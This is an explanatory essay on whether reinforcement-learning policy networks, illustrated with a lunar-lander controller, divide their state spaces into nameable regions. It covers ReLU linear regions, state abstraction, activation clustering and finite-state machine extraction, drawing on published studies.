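# Do reinforcement-learning policies divide their state space into regions that people can name?

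## Policies, state spaces and what a neuron can respond to

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error how to act. The program, called the agent, acts in an environment such as a game, a simulator or a real machine. After each action the environment returns a number, the reward, and training adjusts the agent to increase its total reward over time. Many agents now contain a neural network, a large adjustable formula that turns a description of the situation into an action. Nobody writes down the rule that the trained network follows, so anyone who wants to know it has to recover it from the network.

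One way to look for such regions is to examine the network's internal units, its neurons, one at a time. A 2025 study matched single neurons in controllers for a simulated moon lander with logical formulas. The claim at issue, which comes from that study, is that neurons switch on in regions a person can name, often places such as "left of the landing pad", and that the network divides up the lander's world in this way. Although the claim is easy to picture, it is hard to state precisely because the lander's "world" here is not the screen on which it flies.

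### States, actions and returns

A state is the list of numbers that describes the agent's situation at one moment, and the state space is the set of all such lists. The policy is the rule that maps a state to an action. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), a book-length overview of the field, distinguishes the state of the environment from the observation the agent receives. A robot in a maze may see only the nearest walls, so many places can look alike to it. In simpler tasks the observation reveals the whole state, and the distinction is unnecessary.

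A reward concerns a single step. What training tries to raise is the return, the sum of the rewards from now on, in which later rewards usually count for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. The value function V(s) is the expected return when the agent starts in state s and follows its policy. To choose actions using V, the agent must also predict which state each action leads to. It can avoid that prediction by using the Q-function, Q(s, a), which is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards.

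A Q-network is a neural network that estimates these numbers. It takes in a state and outputs one number per action, and the agent takes the action with the highest number. In Q-learning, as Murphy describes it, when the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, training moves Q(s, a) toward r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Over many such updates, a reward at the end of an episode comes to affect the estimates for the states that led to it.

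The agent's action depends only on which output is largest. If a Q-network's four outputs are 110, 118, 131 and 117, the agent takes the third action, and it would do the same if every output were 50 higher. Part of the network may therefore help to estimate how well things are going without influencing what the agent does next. Other methods train a network to output actions, or probabilities of actions, directly. The hidden layers of these networks work in the same way, and the same questions apply to their neurons.

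### The lunar lander

The running example is a small simulation in which a craft has to settle on a landing pad. It belongs to the library that Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Gymnasium*, describe, an open-source collection of environments with one standard interface, so that researchers can run the same training algorithm on many tasks. According to the Farama Foundation's *Lunar Lander*, the documentation page for the task, the state consists of eight numbers. Their units do not match, and the page gives the factors that convert them:

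| State variable | Multiply by | To get |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position x (the pad is at 0) | 10 | units of length |
| Vertical position y (the pad is at 0) | 6.666 | units of length |
| Horizontal velocity vx | 5 | units per second |
| Vertical velocity vy | 7.5 | units per second |
| Angle | 1 | radians |
| Angular velocity | 2.5 | radians per second |
| Left leg touches the ground | – | yes (1) or no (0) |
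| Right leg touches the ground | – | yes (1) or no (0) |

The factors matter when describing a region in words, because a step of 0.1 in x covers one unit of length, while a step of 0.1 in y covers only two thirds of a unit. A region that is square in the raw numbers is therefore not square on the screen.

A typical state just after the start is (0.005, 1.407, 0.507, −0.153, −0.006, −0.115, 0, 0). The craft is almost exactly above the pad and a little over nine units up. It is drifting right at about two and a half units per second and sinking at a little over one, with neither leg on the ground. The agent has four actions: do nothing, fire the left orientation engine, fire the main engine, or fire the right orientation engine. This version of the task has no throttle because, by a result in control theory, it is best here to run an engine at full power or not at all.

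The reward rises as the craft gets closer to the pad and as it slows down, and it falls as the craft tilts. Each leg in contact with the ground adds 10 points. Each frame of engine fire subtracts 0.3 points for the main engine and 0.03 for a side engine. A safe landing adds 100 points and a crash subtracts 100, and the Farama Foundation counts an episode as solved at 200 points or more. The episode also ends if the craft leaves the side of the screen, where x passes 1, although the declared range of x runs to 2.5. A description of a neuron's behaviour across the nominal state space would therefore include a large region that the craft never reaches in practice.

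The state space has eight dimensions and the screen has two, so each point on the screen corresponds to an enormous number of states, one for each combination of velocities, angle, rotation and leg contact that the craft could have there. "Left of the pad" describes a spatial region, which is a set of states determined by position alone. It contains every state in which x is negative, whatever the other seven numbers are. "Falling fast" might mean that vy is below −0.5, which is a fall faster than 3.75 units per second. This is also a definite region of the state space, but it has no location on the screen, because a craft can fall fast over the pad, far to its left, near the top of the screen or just before it crashes. Most of what a pilot would want to know is non-spatial in this way or combines position with something else, as in "low and still falling fast".

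### What one neuron computes

The networks in such controllers usually consist of fully connected layers, in which every neuron takes in every number that the layer before it puts out. A neuron in the first layer of a lunar-lander network thus takes in all eight state variables. It multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and adds one further constant, the bias:

z = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₈s₈ + b

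The sum z is the pre-activation. The neuron passes z through an activation function, most commonly the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. The teaching notes *Neural Networks* work through a layer of three neurons whose pre-activations for one input are 1.6, −0.75 and 2.05. After the ReLU the activations are 1.6, 0 and 2.05, so for this input the second neuron is off and the other two are on. Münchmeyer and Shiu (2024) explain in *Shallow Neural Network*, a lecture for physics students, that the last step computes each output of the network as a weighted sum of the same activations, with its own weights and constant. In a Q-network for the lander, four such sums give the four estimated returns.

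In this formula, the states with z = 0 form a flat boundary through the state space, and a first-layer neuron is on everywhere on one side of it and off on the other. For the "on" side to be a spatial region, the weights on velocity, angle, rotation and leg contact must all be exactly zero, and training does not specifically drive them to zero.

Suppose a neuron has z = −x − 0.5·vx. If we plotted every state in which it is on as a dot on a map of the screen, it would look like a detector for the left half with a blurred edge. The edge is blurred because the neuron also depends on horizontal velocity. When the craft is at x = 0.1, just right of the pad, the neuron is on if the craft drifts left with vx = −0.4 and off if it hangs still. With the conversion factors from the table, x + 0.5·vx is the horizontal position the craft will reach in one second if it coasts, so the neuron is on when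 the craft is about to be left of the pad. That description is short and useful, but it doesn't name a place, and someone who searched only for thresholds on single variables would miss it.

Neurons in the second layer have more freedom, because they combine activations that the ReLU has already bent. Consider

z = 0.1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(y − 0.5)

This neuron is on when the craft is left of the pad and below y = 0.5, and it switches off soon after the craft moves right or climbs. A single neuron can therefore respond to "low and to the left", but not if it is in the first layer, where a neuron can only divide the space in two along a flat boundary. A neuron can also be on to different degrees. The simpler neuron z = −x outputs 0.05 just left of the pad and 0.9 near the edge of the screen, and a description that records only on and off omits this difference.

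### Four questions inside one claim

A partition, in mathematics, is a division of a set into pieces that do not overlap and together cover everything. The claim that a policy divides its state space into regions that people can name sounds like a single statement about a partition. It contains at least four questions, and the answers can come apart:

- Is there a partition at all, or do the zones overlap or leave gaps?
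- Does position alone define the pieces, or do speed, angle and the rest come into it?
- Can a person name the pieces briefly? A region may depend on position alone and still have an outline too ragged for any short phrase.
- Does the policy use the pieces in choosing actions?

The neuron with z = −x is the easiest case. It is on when x is negative and off otherwise, so it splits the whole state space into two regions. These regions depend only on position, and we can call the "on" region "left of the pad". The split itself is very weak evidence, however, because any neuron that is sometimes on and sometimes off produces one, even with random weights.

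The formula z = −x does not show that the policy uses the split. That depends on the weights from the neuron to the outputs. If the neuron feeds directly into the four estimated returns with a weight of 2 to each, all four rise by 1 when the craft strays to x = −0.5. Their order stays the same, so the neuron has no effect on the action. If the weight is instead 2 to the left orientation engine and 0 to the others, only that engine's estimate rises by 1, and the action changes if that estimate was less than 1 below the highest. The two neurons are on in the same states and would receive the same name, so researchers cannot distinguish them by looking only at where they are on.

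A second example has three neurons. One is on when x is below 0.2, another when x is above −0.2, and the last when y is below 0.5. Their zones are spatial and easy to name: "not far right", "not far left" and "low". A craft at x = 0 and y = 0.3 is in all three zones, and one at x = 0.5 and y = 1 is only in "not far left". Because the zones overlap, single neurons do not partition the space, however well each one matches its name.

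Together, these three neurons still partition the state space. The two horizontal neurons create three bands: one where only "not far right" is on, one where both are on, and one where only "not far left" is on. The altitude neuron cuts each band in two, which makes six pieces that don't overlap. Every ReLU network has a partition of this sort, which is where its linear regions come from, but each piece belongs to a combination of neurons rather than to a single one. Evidence that a network partitions its state space is therefore not evidence that each neuron has its own zone.

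These distinctions matter to anyone who must predict or check a controller. *Learning to Explain* (2025) says that opacity and unpredictability keep most deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, out of real applications, especially those that require cautious and verifiable decisions. Testing the lander on a coarse grid, with ten values for each of the six continuous variables and two for each leg, would mean checking four million states. If the controller's decisions depended only on position, ten values each for x and y would be enough, which is a hundred states.

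Naming a neuron can save an inspector work, but the risk of getting the name wrong is just as large. An inspector who thinks a neuron responds to being "left of the pad", when it responds to being "about to be left of the pad", may test it with slow craft and find that the name fits almost perfectly. The name then fails for a craft that comes in fast from the right, when a landing can go wrong and a correct prediction would be most useful.

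## The regions that every ReLU policy has

Every policy network built from ReLUs partitions its state space into regions, and anyone who has the network's weights can compute these regions exactly. The partition follows from the arithmetic of the ReLU, so it exists even before the network is trained.

### One control law per activation pattern

For a given state, every hidden neuron is either on or off. The activation pattern is the list of these settings, with 1 for on and 0 for off. If we know the pattern, we can multiply each neuron's pre-activation by its 1 or 0 instead of applying the ReLU, and get the same activation.

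Take a network with one hidden layer of n neurons and a single output a, such as the thrust of an engine. Neuron i has incoming weights wᵢ, bias bᵢ and pattern entry dᵢ, and it feeds into the output with weight cᵢ. Then

a = c₁d₁(w₁·s + b₁) + … + cₙdₙ(wₙ·s + bₙ) + c₀

where w·s is the weighted sum of the state variables and c₀ is the output's own constant. While the pattern stays the same, the d's are fixed numbers, and we can collect the terms:

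a = (c₁d₁w₁ + … + cₙdₙwₙ)·s + constant

As long as no neuron switches on or off, the action is a weighted sum of the state variables plus a constant. Control engineers call such a rule an affine feedback law, or control law for short. When a neuron switches, its term enters or leaves the sum, and a different control law applies. In deeper networks, substituting each layer's output into the next gives a single control law for each pattern of active neurons.

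The states that share a pattern form a linear region. Each state has exactly one pattern, so the regions cannot overlap or leave gaps. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018) proves that each region is a convex polytope, a flat-sided body without dents or holes. The sides are flat because, once the pattern in the earlier layers is fixed, a unit's being "on" or "off" is a linear inequality in the state variables.

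The flat boundaries of first-layer neurons are usually oblique, which means that they cut across position, velocity and angle together. Suppose a lander neuron has

z = x + 0.5·vx + 0.3·angle − 0.1

It switches at x = 0.1 for an upright craft with no sideways motion, and at x = −0.16 for one drifting right at vx = 0.4 and tilted by 0.2 radians.

A boundary from a later layer is flat in stretches and bends where it meets a boundary from an earlier layer, as Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) explain in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*. They propose that researchers study networks through these regions.

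### Three neurons worked by hand

Imagine a craft on a straight rail with a target at x = 0. Its state has only two numbers, position x and velocity v, so its state space fits on a sheet of paper. The action a is a push, positive to the right. A made-up controller has three hidden neurons, A, B and C:

- z_A = x + v
- z_B = −x + v + 2
- z_C = x + 2v − 2

Its output is

a = −2·ReLU(z_A) + ReLU(z_B) − ReLU(z_C) − 2

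Each pre-activation is zero along a straight line. Line A divides the sheet into two regions, and line B crosses A to make four. Line C crosses A and B at separate points, so it passes through three of the four regions and splits each in two, for a total of seven.

Three neurons have eight possible on-off patterns, so one never occurs. The missing pattern has C on and the other two off. It can't occur because v is at most −1 when A and B are both off, but v must be above 2 for C to be on while A is off.

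At x = 0 and v = 0.5, neurons A and B are on and C is off. The output is then −2(x + v) + (−x + v + 2) − 2, which simplifies to

a = −3x − v

This is the law of a damped spring: it pushes the craft back toward the target and resists its motion. At x = 1 and v = 1 all three neurons are on, and the law becomes

a = −4x − 3v + 2

The controller now reacts three times as strongly to each unit of velocity. Both formulas give the same push on line C, where the two regions meet, so the action never jumps when the craft crosses the line.

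The spring-like region is a triangle with corners at (1, −1), (2, 0) and (−2, 2). It is small and simple, but it cannot be described by position alone. At x = 0, a craft moving right at 0.5 is inside the triangle, while one moving right at 1.5 is outside it.

### How many regions there can be

In a state space of d dimensions, the largest number of regions that n flat cuts can make is

C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d)

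where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Three cuts in two dimensions give 1 + 3 + 3 = 7. One layer of 64 neurons on eight continuous inputs gives at most about 5.1 billion.

The lander's limit is lower because its two leg-contact variables are always either 0 or 1. The other six variables allow about 83 million regions for each of the four leg combinations, or roughly 333 million in all. That is still over eighty times the four million states in the coarse test grid described earlier. If a policy has anywhere near that many regions, an inspector gains nothing by checking them one at a time.

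These are upper limits, and in deep networks the maximum grows exponentially with the number of layers. Typical networks stay far below it. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) showed that in networks with random starting weights, the average number of patterns is bounded by the number of neurons raised to the power of the input dimension, regardless of depth. In their experiments the bound stayed tight during training, even on memorization tasks, which should require as many patterns as possible. A survey, *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), states that a network with N neurons and d inputs, where N is larger than d, has an expected number of patterns on the order of (TN)ᵈ/d!, where T depends on the network's parameters. If T stays the same, doubling the neurons in a network with eight inputs multiplies the expected number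 by 256.

*Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) also shows that the average number of regions along a line is proportional to the number of neurons times the length of the line. This result is easier to apply to a controller, since an agent traces a path through its state space and never visits most of it.

### What happens to the regions in training

Researchers can plot the regions when the state has two dimensions. Cohan (2021) did so in *Visualizing and Understanding Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, a project report from the University of British Columbia. In Cohan's task, an agent starts at rest at x = 0 and has to reach x = 100 by choosing its acceleration. Cohan computed the activation pattern at each point on a grid covering part of the state space and gave each pattern its own colour.

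In the plots, the regions became finer near the goal and along the agent's path as the networks trained. One briefly trained network with two layers of four neurons had 14 regions in the window, and the agent's path passed through nine of them. Among networks with the same number of neurons, deeper ones had fewer regions, but the agent visited a larger share of them. Cohan suggested that this share, rather than the total number of regions, measures how expressive a policy is. These results come from one very simple task, and the method misses regions outside the window and can miss thin ones between grid points.

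*Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues, 2022) was a larger study that followed and, by its own account, the first to examine the regions of such policies in detail. It used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. In the four main tasks, simulated bodies called HalfCheetah, Walker, Ant and Swimmer learn to move forward. For each task, the researchers trained 18 network shapes, with 32 to 192 neurons in one to four layers, from five random seeds for two million steps.

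HalfCheetah has 17 inputs, too many for a complete map of its regions. Cohan and colleagues joined successive states with straight segments and calculated exactly where neurons switch on or off along each segment. They divided the number of switches by the length of the path and the number of neurons to get a density. They measured this density along a fixed path from the fully trained policy, which they ran through every earlier version of the network, and along the path that each version itself took.

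The number of crossings along the fixed path rose by only about 50% over training. Normalized densities agreed to within about 30% across all the network shapes, so the number of regions along a path grows roughly with the number of neurons, as Hanin and Rolnick had found for image classifiers. Deeper networks had slightly denser regions.

Along the path of the policy as it trained, crossings also rose, but their density fell. The agent moved through more of the state space as it learned to run, so its path lengthened faster than the number of crossings grew. By the end, the density was in the same range as on the fixed path and on paths made by random actions. The researchers had expected regions to become much finer where the policy spends its time, to allow finer control, but they found little of this.

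They also trained a policy on a version of the lunar lander with continuous engine power. Density along the fixed path rose gradually, as in the other tasks. Density along the current path did not fall, however, because the lander's path stops lengthening once the agent learns to land.

Cohan and colleagues trained new networks of the same shapes to copy the actions of trained HalfCheetah policies, a method called behaviour cloning. The copies earned similar returns but had far fewer crossings and lower densities, which showed no general rise. Two networks can therefore do about equally well at a task with quite different partitions. However, the copies also started from differently drawn weights, which the researchers name as a possible cause of the differences.

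These measurements count boundaries but don't record their positions or orientations. Training could move and rotate every boundary to mark something meaningful without changing the count. The modest rise in crossings is therefore evidence against the idea that a policy learns by dividing the states it usually visits into ever smaller regions, but not evidence that the boundaries are placed arbitrarily.

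### Regions without learning

The existence of these regions isn't evidence of what a policy has learned, because a ReLU network with random weights has them too. Similarly, any three lines in a plane divide it into seven regions, unless two are parallel or all three meet at one point.

Cohan and colleagues set the hidden-layer biases of their networks to zero at the start, so every first-layer boundary passed through the origin before training. In two dimensions, three such lines make six regions instead of the maximum of seven. Training can change the arrangement, but the regions already cover the whole state space before it begins. In the same study, the number of boundaries crossed along random lines through the origin barely changed between the start and end of training.

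An untrained policy therefore has regions with exact edges and a definite control law in each, so finding linear regions in a trained lander doesn't show that it learned to divide its state space into zones. To connect the regions with learning, a researcher has to find a property that the trained network has and the untrained one lacks.

Black and colleagues made such a comparison in an image classifier by counting the boundaries between two images and dividing by the distance between them. In the trained network, boundaries were sparser between images of the same class than between images of different classes. The untrained network had no such difference. The effect was small, though it grew in layers closer to the output. A comparable test for the lander might check whether boundaries are denser between states that call for different engines than between states that call for the same one.

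### Reading regions one at a time

Recent work has tried to use the regions of policies as well as count them. *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (Woods, Ryan and Alexander, 2026) uses a region to explain why a policy took an action. The method reads off the activation pattern for the current state and writes down the inequality that each neuron contributes. It then adds inequalities that make the chosen action's output the largest, and removes every inequality that the others already imply. The remaining inequalities exactly describe the part of the region in which the policy chooses the same action.

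For a lander network with 64 hidden neurons and four actions, the list starts with 67 inequalities, each with up to eight weights and a constant. Some will drop out, but the rest mix all the input variables. Woods and colleagues themselves call such explanations "arguably not very satisfying" because the constraints are numerous and complex. They suggest training networks with many zero weights, which would shorten each inequality. Their argument is theoretical, and they have not yet tested the explanations on users.

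Other papers show that the pieces can be useful. In *End-to-end QP-based policies* (2026), a controller that solves a small optimization problem at each step has the same piecewise form as a ReLU network with one hidden layer. On a pendulum that starts near its hanging position, the controller applies different control laws in different regions. Together they first pump energy into the swing and then hold the pendulum upright. Without the partition, the policy would have only one linear law for both jobs. The partition is therefore necessary here, but its regions still don't have short names.

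Engineers can also build a network with regions they already understand. *Reinforcement Learning-based Control via Y-wise Affine Neural Networks (YANNs)* (2025) starts from a controller whose regions and control laws were computed in advance by solving an optimization problem, and builds them into the network before training. The designers can then locate the nodes that govern each region, whereas in an ordinary policy a researcher has to discover which nodes matter. Theory may eventually help. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) develops a framework for how regions are distributed near a network's data, though for networks in general rather than for policies.

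### Could the regions merge into a few meaningful ones?

A defender of nameable zones can reply that the number of regions is irrelevant, because many neighbouring regions may have nearly the same control law. In the hand example, the law changes from −3x − v to −4x − 3v + 2 when the craft crosses line C. If neuron C fed into the output with a weight of −0.01 instead of −1, the new law would be −3.01x − 1.02v + 0.02, and the two regions could be treated as one for practical purposes.

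Two regions that share a boundary typically differ only in whether a single neuron is active. In a network with one hidden layer, crossing neuron j's boundary changes the weights of the control law by cⱼwⱼ, the product of the neuron's outgoing and incoming weights. Black and colleagues conclude that neighbouring regions should compute similar functions unless some neurons have unusually large weights. They propose treating each group of similar neighbouring regions as the unit that carries meaning.

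Evidence from image classifiers supports the premise. In *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?*, Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues (2022) compared the number of regions along a path between images with how far the network's output departs from a straight line along that path. The two were almost unrelated, with rank correlations between −0.15 and 0.27 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. When they made one type of network wider, the number of regions kept rising, but beyond a certain width the output departed less from a straight line, so the extra regions were increasingly alike.

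The same may not be true of policies, and counting crossings cannot show whether it is. A researcher would have to compute the control law on both sides of each boundary that a policy crosses in practice and measure how much it changes. For the lander, the relevant laws are the differences between the four outputs, because only the order of the outputs decides the action. The variables would also need a common scale before their weights could be compared, because angle and horizontal position have different ranges.

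Comparing neighbouring regions is not enough, because small changes add up. If each of a hundred crossings increases the reaction to velocity by 1%, the last region reacts 2.7 times as strongly as the first, although no two neighbours differ noticeably. Any two regions in a merged group therefore have to react similarly, even if they are far apart.

The number of groups also depends on how much difference the researcher tolerates. A related problem arises when researchers replace a policy with a few linear controllers, as in *Explainable RL Policies by Distilling to Locally-Specialized Linear Policies* (2025) and *ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026). *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (2026) divided the same policy into nine regions when the method's minimum distance was 0.3 and three when it was 0.6. A claim that a policy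 has "about five zones" therefore needs to hold over a range of tolerances.

The tolerance also has to suit the size of the network's control laws. Cohan and colleagues started their policies with very small output weights, so before training all the control laws were close to zero and to each other. With a fixed tolerance, almost any such network would seem to go from one zone to many as it learned, because its outputs grew. Measuring each change relative to the typical size of the network's control laws would avoid this.

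Passing all these tests would show only that a policy has a few distinct ways of acting. To show that its zones are places, the researcher would have to find that the borders left after merging depend on x and y and hardly at all on speed, angle or rotation. The same result would also have to appear in policies trained from other random seeds and be absent from untrained networks.

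## Grouping states by the policy's action, value or internal state

A trained policy usually has far too many linear regions to inspect one at a time, so researchers who want a readable description of its behaviour group states more coarsely. They can group two states together if the agent takes the same action in both, if both have the same expected return, or if both produce similar activations in the network. These rules can divide the same state space quite differently.

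### A braking task with three partitions

Take the craft on a straight rail again, with position x, velocity v and a target at x = 0. The push now lies between −1 and 1 and equals the craft's acceleration, and the craft has to come to rest at the target in the shortest possible time. Qi, Yin and Yang (2024), in *Control-oriented Clustering of Visual Latent Representation*, a study of robot controllers that work from images, use this task as an opening example. The best policy always pushes at full strength:

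- push right if x < −½v|v|
- push left if x > −½v|v|

The border between the two rules is a curve. It contains the states from which full braking stops the craft exactly at the target.

If the reward is −1 per unit of time, without discounting, the value of a state is −T, where T is the time the craft still needs. Where the craft starts by pushing left, T = v + 2√(x + ½v²). Where it starts by pushing right, the same formula holds with the signs of x and v reversed.

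Suppose a network that follows this policy has four neurons in its first hidden layer: ReLU(x), ReLU(−x), ReLU(v) and ReLU(−v). The first is on when the craft is right of the target, the second when it is left of the target, the third when it is moving right, and the fourth when it is moving left.

| State | Action | Time needed | Neurons that are on |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 4, at rest | push left | 4 | right of target |
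| x = 1, at rest | push left | 2 | right of target |
| x = −1, at rest | push right | 2 | left of target |
| x = −1, v = 2 | push left | 4 | left of target, moving right |

Grouping by action separates the state at rest at x = −1 from the other three. Grouping by value pairs the two states that need 4 units of time and the two that need 2. Grouping by active neurons gives three groups, because only the two states to the right of the target have the same active neurons. The last two rows also show that position alone doesn't determine the action, since the policy pushes in opposite directions at the same position at two different speeds.

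Grouping by internal state also requires choosing how to measure similarity. The states x = 4 and x = 1 turn on the same neuron, but their activations are 3 apart. The activations for x = 1 and x = −1 are only 1.4 apart, even though these states turn on different neurons. A method that groups by distance could therefore join x = 1 and x = −1, which a method based on activation patterns would separate.

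### What a grouping has to preserve

The theory of reinforcement learning has a name for such groupings, state abstraction, and the standard classification comes from Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the usual mathematical model of an environment, with its states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. In a later summary, Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, define an abstraction as a function φ that assigns each state to an abstract state. They list five types, from the most demanding to the least, according to what φ preserves:

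- the rewards and transitions of a single step
- the action-values Q(s, a) under every policy
- the action-values under the optimal policy
- the optimal action and its value
- the optimal action alone

The two states in the table that need 4 units of time share an optimal action and its value, so the fourth type can merge them. The third type can't, because the same mistake causes a different delay in each state. Pushing right for a tenth of a time unit delays a craft at rest at x = 4 by about 0.2 units, but delays the craft already moving quickly toward the target by nearly 0.6.

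The type of abstraction also determines which variables seem to matter. Walsh and colleagues give an example with four state variables: coordinates X and Y, a colour and a counter. An abstraction that preserves the optimal action-values needs X, Y and the colour. One that preserves only the best action and its value needs X and Y, and one that preserves only the best action needs just X.

Walsh and colleagues report that planning within any of the first four types yields an optimal policy for the original problem, but that planning with the last and coarsest type can fail. In the braking task, moving from x = 4 to x = 1 halves the remaining time. If both are the same abstract state, a planner has no information about that progress.

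These definitions concern optimal policies. Researchers apply them to a trained network by substituting the network's own actions or estimates, which may be wrong. The theory still gives a reason to expect different training methods to produce different groupings. A Q-network must estimate returns, so it has to distinguish states that a network trained only to choose actions could treat alike.

### Maps of hidden activations

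Researchers often look for groups of states inside a network by recording the activations of a hidden layer and plotting them. Zahavy, Ben Zrihem and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, did this with deep Q-networks that played the Atari games Breakout, Seaquest and Pacman from images. They recorded the 512 activations of the last hidden layer for 120,000 game states, reduced each set of activations to 50 numbers, and used t-SNE to plot the states in two dimensions. They then coloured the points by features such as the ball's position and interpreted the clusters by hand.

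In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks, and a good strategy is to dig a tunnel through the wall and send the ball above it. One set of clusters contained states where the agent was digging the tunnel, and another contained states where it had finished. Within each set, the clusters differed by the ball's position and direction. In the Seaquest map, clusters differed by the submarine's oxygen level and whether the agent had collected a diver. In the Pacman map, they differed by the number of bricks left and the agent's location. Position helped define many of the groups, but rarely on its own.

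Zahavy and colleagues concluded that the networks group the state space hierarchically and that this explains their success. The best evidence is that once the agent entered the tunnel-digging clusters, it stayed in them until the tunnel was complete. A bug in the game that let the ball through an unfinished tunnel also produced a separate cluster, with high value estimates like those of the other tunnel clusters. But the study didn't test whether less successful networks lack such groups. Some clusters also matched obvious differences in the images, such as a flickering oxygen bar or the blank frames at the start of a game, which an untrained network might separate too.

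A larger study, *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018), used similar maps for agents that played Capture the Flag, a team game in a three-dimensional world. The agents' internal states clustered by combinations of flag status, type of room and whether the player was waiting to re-enter the game. The researchers also defined 200 yes-or-no features of the game and trained a simple classifier to read each one from the agent's internal state. For "both flags are away from their bases and nobody holds them", the classifier scored 91% on a scale where guessing gives 50%. It scored 70% with a baseline agent that had trained only against itself.

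Some single neurons closely matched a particular situation. One was active if and only if the agent's teammate held the flag. Jaderberg and colleagues report that this information was spread over many neurons after about 45,000 training games and was in a single neuron after about 200,000. This supports the idea that neurons can acquire nameable meanings during training. But the situation this neuron matched has no fixed location, because a teammate can carry the flag anywhere on the map.

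### Islands that t-SNE can create

The clusters on these maps may not be real, because t-SNE can produce separate clusters from data that have no gaps. The method gives each pair of points a similarity proportional to exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between them. It sets the width σ separately for each point, so that every point has roughly the same effective number of neighbours. Then it moves the points in the plane until their similarities there, which fall off more slowly with distance, match the original ones as closely as possible.

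The exponential is 0.61 at a distance of one σ and about 0.000004 at five, so the map contains almost no information about whether two groups are five σ apart or fifty. Data that vary in six directions, like the lander's continuous variables, also can't fit in a plane without folding or tearing. t-SNE is designed to keep close neighbours together, and the tears can look like borders.

Uneven sampling has a similar effect. If an agent hovers at two heights and drops quickly from one to the other, the recording contains thousands of states at each height and only a few between them. The map will probably show two separate clusters even if the network represents height continuously.

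ReLU networks give a further reason for doubt, because their activations change continuously with their input. If a lander can drift smoothly from one state to another, the activations follow an unbroken path between them. A leg touching the ground is an exception, because that input jumps from 0 to 1. In some parts of the state space, though, a small change in the state can cause a large change in the activations.

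A researcher can look for abrupt changes in the original layer's activations instead of on the map. For example, the researcher could move a lander from x = −0.5 on one island to x = 0.5 on another in 100 equal steps, with everything else fixed. If every step changes the activations by about the same amount, the gap between the islands came from the sampling or from t-SNE. If one or two steps account for most of the change, the network has a sharp border there. Repeating the measurement on an untrained network would show whether training created the border. Zahavy and colleagues describe no such check, so their islands only suggest where to look for borders.

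### Clusters measured against chosen classes

Qi and colleagues skipped the map and measured clustering directly in the layer. Their controllers learn by copying demonstrations, not from reward, so their results are indirect evidence about reinforcement learning.

They first trained a small network to copy the best policy for the braking task from 15,000 examples. Its last hidden layer had three neurons, whose activations gathered during training into three clusters, one for each action: push right, push left, and do nothing once at rest on the target. In a perfectly clustered network of this kind, starting at rest from x = 4 and from x = 1 produces nearly identical activations, although reaching the target takes twice as long from x = 4.

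Qi and colleagues then turned to the lunar lander. A reinforcement-learning policy that received the usual state variables played the game, and a second network learned to copy its actions from images. The second network's visual features, the numbers its image-processing part passes on, clustered by the lander's four actions. One of the measures of clustering compares the spread within two classes with the distance d between their averages:

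(σ₁² + σ₂²) / (2d²)

σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances of the two classes, and the measure is zero when each class has shrunk to a point. Its average over all pairs of actions approached zero by the end of training.

Continuous actions don't provide natural classes for grouping states. For a task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block to a target, the researchers grouped states by the signs of the horizontal distance, vertical distance and difference in angle between block and target. This gives eight classes that a person can easily name, such as "the target is to the lower left and the block must turn clockwise". A network trained on 500 human demonstrations developed features that clustered by these classes. Grouping the same data by similar actions did not reveal such clusters.

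This is the closest any of these studies comes to "low and to the left" as a unit of representation. But the researchers chose the classes in advance, and the measure can be low even without separate clusters. For example, if the features were just the two distances and the angle, each spread evenly between −1 and 1, they would fill a cube with no gaps, yet the average score across the eight classes would be about 0.17. Only a score well below that would suggest separate groups.

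Qi and colleagues also divided the same space into 64 and 216 classes and found slightly weaker clustering. If the features had shrunk to eight points, the finer classes within each of the original eight would have coincided. The result better fits features that still vary with position inside each class. When demonstrations were scarce, first training the visual part to form the eight clusters improved performance by 10% to 35%, so the classes are useful for control even if networks don't form them sharply on their own.

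### Finite-state machines from policies with memory

Some policies are recurrent: the network carries a memory, stored as a list of numbers, from one step to the next. In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) turned such policies into finite-state machines. Each machine has a limited set of memory states, each with a fixed action, and a table that gives the next memory state for each pair of current state and observation.

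The researchers trained a second network to compress the policy's memory into a short code, whose entries are each −1, 0 or 1, and to rebuild the memory from that code. They did the same for the features extracted from the image. They then inserted both networks into the policy, retrained it where the score dropped, and recorded which codes appeared in play. Finally, they used a standard algorithm to merge memory states that did not need to be kept separate in the resulting table.

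On small artificial tasks with known answers, the method recovered the exact smallest machine in 11 of 12 cases. For the Atari game Pong, it reduced 373 to 383 recorded memory states to three or four, and the policy kept its perfect score of 21. Scores dropped more in other games. In Breakout, the score fell from 773 to between 377 and 423, partly because the machine did not press the button that starts the second board, a rare event in the recordings.

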